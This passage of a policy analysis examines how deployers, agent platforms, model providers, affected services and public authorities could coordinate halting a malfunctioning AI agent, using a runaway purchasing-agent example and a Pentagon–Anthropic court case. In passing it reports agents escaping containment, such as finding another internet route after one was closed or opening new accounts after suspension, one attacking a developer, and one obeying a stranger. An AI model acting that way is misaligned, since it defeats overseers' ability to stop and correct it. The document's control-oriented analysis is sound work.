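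Some evidence suggests that people who could stop a harmful AI system often lack a reason to do so. Perez found 972 incidents in which nobody stopped such a system, and judged that in 340 of them someone already had the means to stop it. More liability for inaction might have helped in some of those cases. In the other 632, someone would first have needed a new legal power or technical control. These incidents cover all kinds of AI, not just agents, and Kolt (2026) cautions that monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Liability can't make an employee notice a loop that lasts three minutes, but it can persuade a company to install an automatic limit in advance.

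### Does fear of a wrongful claim delay a halt?

Suppose the supplier reports the loop and the platform needs 15 minutes to check. Leaving the session running costs the supplier $7,500 if the report is true, while pausing it costs the retailer perhaps $200 in delayed orders if the report is false. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the report has even a 3 per cent chance of being true. But if the platform could only suspend the retailer's whole account, and this made another agent miss the deadline for ordering fresh food worth $20,000 in sales, waiting would be cheaper even if the report were certainly true.

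The platform's customer could demand compensation for a mistaken pause, while the supplier might have no claim against the platform for orders that arrived during a delay. The platform would then have a financial reason to wait, even when a pause would prevent far more harm than it caused. A model provider whose contract excludes liability for suspensions should mostly be free of this concern.

The recorded incidents do not show how common such delays are. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue on 27 June, although no customer could have sued them for stopping it. AISI ended its own runs within an hour of an alert. A platform that interrupts a paying customer's business faces a harder choice than either.

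Zhang and Xu suggest safeguards for emergency suspensions of certified agents, and the same safeguards would suit a platform that pauses an agent. A suspension should be time-limited and based on logged technical reasons. If the danger is immediate and severe, the suspension can come before a full review. Otherwise, the agent's provider should receive notice and a chance to fix the fault or appeal. A law could protect companies that follow these steps in good faith from claims over honest mistakes, as long as they keep the suspension narrow.

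## Who should lead when no party can contain the incident alone?

Protection from lawsuits would make companies more willing to halt an agent, but someone still has to coordinate them. The leader keeps track of what is still running, calls whoever controls it and checks that it has stopped, but need not carry out every halt itself. No company should wait for the leader before protecting its own systems.

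### Five possible leaders

The retailer granted the permission the agent is using and knows what the agent was supposed to do. Only its staff can say whether the shops needed forty cases of paper towels or 24,000. Perez observes that deployers such as banks, hospitals and airlines encounter AI failures before the model's provider does. But an airline employs engineers who can examine aircraft it didn't build and challenge the manufacturer, while the retailer has no such staff for its agent. It would have to lead the response relying on what the other companies told it.

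The platform has most of the facts the retailer lacks. Its logs show each order and each confirmation the software failed to read, and its engineers can pause a single session. They can also check whether the same fault is affecting other retailers. However, the platform may be at fault, which would give it a reason to play the incident down.

A model provider can connect events that look unrelated to everyone else. If agents on ten platforms began misbehaving in the same way, each platform might see one odd case while the provider saw all ten. The provider may also be the only company willing to act when the deployer is hostile, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 were. But the provider may still miss an incident. Anthropic apparently learned from AISI that Mythos 5 had attacked a real developer.

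The affected service has the clearest evidence of harm and nothing to gain from delay. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI began to stop the test. But a service can act only on its own systems, and there are economic reasons to limit even that power. In Zhang and Xu's model, users and agent makers spend money adapting an agent to a particular service, and they invest less if the service can later shut the agent out at will. If the service could never refuse an agent, however, agent makers would spend too little on safety, because other people would bear part of the harm. The argument concerns lasting access, and the protection Zhang and Xu propose does not cover agents that ignore rate limits, so a service could still block such agents in an emergency.

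A public coordinator would have no commercial stake and could contact companies that don't know each other. Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. ICANN, the organisation that oversees internet domain names, brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Such cooperation might be harder to arrange after an agent incident, because some of the companies would be admitting that their own product caused the harm.

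Perez points out that even a single authority with control of every halting point would still need a way to contact each company, a sequence for the halts and a way to verify each one. Dividing the power among agencies makes coordination even harder. Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five senior US officials without naming a leader, and none of them was involved when the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's models offline in June.

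| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Reach | Side effects | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (retailer) | Minute 50, if the supplier has to telephone | What it wanted the agent to do | Its own agents and permissions | Mostly on its own business | Strong, unless it is the attacker |
| Agent platform | Minute 80 through the retailer; much sooner with a direct contact | Logs, credentials and the program itself | Every session it runs | Small, if it can pause one session | Mixed: it may fear its customer or want to hide a fault |
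| Model provider | Minute 110 in the example; sooner if it spots a pattern | Requests from many customers, with little context | Every agent that uses its servers | Large, if it can't separate customers | Weak when only outsiders suffer |
| Affected service (supplier) | Two minutes after noticing | The harm, but not its cause | Its own systems | May block genuine customers | Strong, but it may also want to exclude competitors |
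| Public coordinator | From 90 minutes, in June's export order, to weeks | Whatever others report | Potentially every company in its jurisdiction | Large, if the order is broad | No financial stake, but small incidents come last |

The platform should usually lead. It can stop the agent everywhere with the narrowest halt, and it can use its logs to trace where else the agent has been. If the retailer runs the agent's program itself, it has the same advantages and should lead instead. The model provider is the better leader when the deployer is hostile or the fault lies in the model.

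When nobody knows who runs the agent, the affected service has to start the response, ideally with a national response team helping to trace the operator. A public authority should take over if serious harm spreads across many organisations, or if a company that could stop the harm refuses to.

### Perez's duty to keep every halt working

Perez would require each party that controls a halting point to maintain a means of stopping the agent there and use it when ordered, rather than put one company in charge. The party with the authority to order a halt need not be the one that carries it out. For example, a regulator could order the platform to end a session, or a contract could let the retailer order it.

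Perez cites the incident study to support this duty, but few of the study's cases involve software agents. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown on 20 September is better evidence. A duty to maintain the shutdown would have given the company another reason to test it beforehand.

Since several companies may have to act, Perez also wants them to agree on an interruption plan before deployment. The plan would bind everyone needed for the halt. Existing plans cover one company's own system. Under Microsoft's internal AI standard, for instance, developers must describe how they can turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. A joint plan for the purchasing agent would need the same information from the platform and the model provider, and contacts at each.

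Letting more people order a halt gives an impostor more people to imitate. Perez would have whoever receives the order check who is giving it and whether that person may order that particular halt. The employee who asked for paper towels might be entitled to stop that session but not every agent the retailer runs. The agent must have no part in this check, because it might obey a stranger, as one of Shapira and colleagues' agents did.

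Perez's proposed emergency power for public agencies would support these private arrangements, but agencies could use it only to prevent serious and imminent harm, so it would not cover the paper towel loop.

Perez would also give more weight to what deployers know. A deployer reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act would tell the provider and the authority at the same time, rather than telling the provider first. If a deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. This would help more in slower cases, such as a recruitment agent that rejects older applicants, than in a loop that someone has to stop within minutes.

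### Who decides, and who may restart the agent

A plan made before deployment can't bind an affected service that nobody expected the agent to reach. OpenAI could hardly have agreed on a plan with Hugging Face for a test it meant to keep offline. Perez also doesn't say who should write the plan or settle a disagreement during an incident.

Suppose the supplier reports duplicate orders, the retailer insists that they are genuine, and the platform can't tell who is right. The session should be paused briefly, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than mistakenly letting the session continue. The retailer could then decide whether to keep using the agent elsewhere, and the supplier could decide whether to accept its orders, without first settling who was right. But if the agent threatened people who could not protect themselves, someone with public authority would have to decide.

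Similarly, under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that disputes a federal order could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

Perez's emergency orders would name who may certify that it is safe to restart, but private halts would have no such rule. If the platform, the retailer and the supplier had each stopped something, each might lift its own halt, believing the others were still in place.

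The return of Anthropic's models after June's export order is a partial precedent. The government validated Anthropic's repair, and access returned in stages. A private restart could work the same way, with the supplier checking the repair instead of the government.

### Harm to uninvolved customers

Stopping an agent at the model provider can easily cost more than the incident. Suppose the provider can't tell the retailer's requests from those of the platform's 2,000 other customers, so it has to suspend the platform's whole account. If each of those customers loses $50 an hour without the model, the suspension costs them $100,000 an hour in total. The loop costs the supplier $30,000 an hour if the supplier does nothing, and almost nothing more once it blocks the agent. The suspension would therefore be worthwhile only if the agent were flooding at least four suppliers that could not block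 it themselves.

The provider should therefore act late in an ordinary malfunction, unless the platform labels each customer's requests. It also has more reason to act early when the agent is stealing data or damaging equipment, because a few minutes of access may cause harm that a refund can't repair.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's control

Some customers see a provider's continuing control over its model as a danger in itself. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an official's memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights. The official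 also doubted that the company would keep its software working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation.

Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no kill switch and could not see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the government would still be concerned even if Anthropic had no real-time kill switch, because the model was unpredictable, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

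On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas's majority opinion relied on a slower form of control, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, also reports the court's statement that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

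The majority's reading of the law could also make providers that sell to the Pentagon wary of keeping an emergency halt. The statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word required a bad motive, so a halt kept purely for safety would arguably fit both definitions.

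Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also thinks the majority read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

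In the appeals case, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the matter was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already set aside a parallel exclusion, made under a narrower law, as unlawful retaliation. The judge called the government's record "slim" in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

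The appeals ruling concerns national-security purchasing and a dispute over permitted uses, so it does not stop a provider from cutting off a retailer's runaway agent. But it gives providers a reason to offer some customers models that the providers can't switch off remotely. Those customers should therefore be able to stop the agent themselves, and should test this before deployment.

### Services without staff and models without a provider

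A volunteer who maintains free software can't be on call for emergencies. Small services need automatic protections, and the companies that host them are the obvious ones to provide these. A host could limit how quickly new accounts submit changes and suspend an account after a credible complaint. This approach has limits, since AISI's agents opened new accounts after GitHub suspended theirs in July, but the suspensions slowed the agents without requiring a student or a maintainer to find the operator.

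Volunteers whose projects are affected should not have to lead the response. A platform that discovers its agent in a volunteer's project should pause the agent at once and then contact both the volunteer and the host. If neither replies, it should keep the agent paused.

Open-weight models are less of a problem when a cloud company runs them for its customers. That company can stop answering an agent just as Anthropic or OpenAI could, and Perez's emergency orders would also cover it. If the retailer ran the model on its own machines, the retailer would take over the provider's role in the incident response.

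A hostile operator with a private copy would not cooperate with anyone. The police or another authority might need days to find the machine and have it disconnected, so affected services would have to rely on blocking the agent in the meantime.

### An order of action for the purchasing agent

The order below combines Perez's proposal with lessons from the recorded incidents. No law, contract or framework prescribes it. The order assumes that the supplier notices the duplicates at minute 20, has an emergency number for the platform, and can hold the platform to a 15-minute limit for pausing a session.

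| Step | Who acts | Action | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local block | Supplier | Refuses the agent's orders, holds those already in its warehouse system, and calls the platform and the retailer | By minute 22 |
| 2. Revocation | Retailer | Withdraws the agent's access in its supplier account and tells staff not to reconnect it | As soon as it gets the call |
| 3. Halt of the program | Platform | Pauses the session, turns off automatic restarts, clears queued orders and scheduled tasks, and saves the logs | By minute 37 |
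| 4. Account-level halt | Model provider | Stops answering the retailer's agents, or the whole platform if it can't separate them | Only if step 3 fails and others remain at risk |
| 5. Confirmation | Supplier | Checks that the agent has stopped trying to place orders | Ten minutes after the last halt |
| 6. Restart | Retailer | Authorises a limited trial, once the platform has repaired the fault and the supplier agrees | After the repair |

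The supplier accepts 220 orders before the block and refuses about 150 more while the platform responds. It should keep counting refusals to check whether the later halts have worked. If attempts continue after the platform reports pausing the session, something else, such as a retry script, is still running. At ten attempts a minute, ten minutes without one would suggest that the halts have worked, although the agent might have moved to another supplier. The platform should therefore search its logs for orders sent elsewhere and warn whoever received them.

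Confirming that a system has stopped running needs to be a separate step, because companies can easily assume that a halt has worked. Perez notes that none of the EU AI Act's duties to act or notify requires anyone to do this. The supplier is a better judge of whether the system has stopped than the platform, which may be eager to declare the incident over.

The first three steps don't depend on one another. If the retailer doesn't answer, the platform should still pause the session, and the retailer can withdraw access before the platform has found the fault. If an agent works around its limits, it would be safer to revoke its access and halt the program at the same time, because OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet after staff in July closed the route they knew of. The affected service should still block such an agent immediately, since waiting for a coordinated halt could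 give the agent time to steal more data.

The supplier doesn't know which model the agent uses, so it can't call the provider if the platform fails to respond. The retailer's contract with the platform should give the provider's emergency number and let the retailer use it after 15 minutes without a reply. The provider could then ask for the session ID and evidence of the missed deadline before it interrupts anyone's service. If it has to suspend the whole platform, it should restore service to the other customers as soon as the platform has isolated the retailer's agent, without waiting for the software repair.

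For the restart, the supplier could issue a new token that allows one order of 40 cases. Someone at the retailer would place a real order through the agent and check with the platform that the software had read the confirmation correctly. The supplier could then raise the limit to 200 cases a day. The retailer gives the final approval because it will pay for the goods, but it can't overrule the supplier's block or restart the agent while the platform is still repairing the software.
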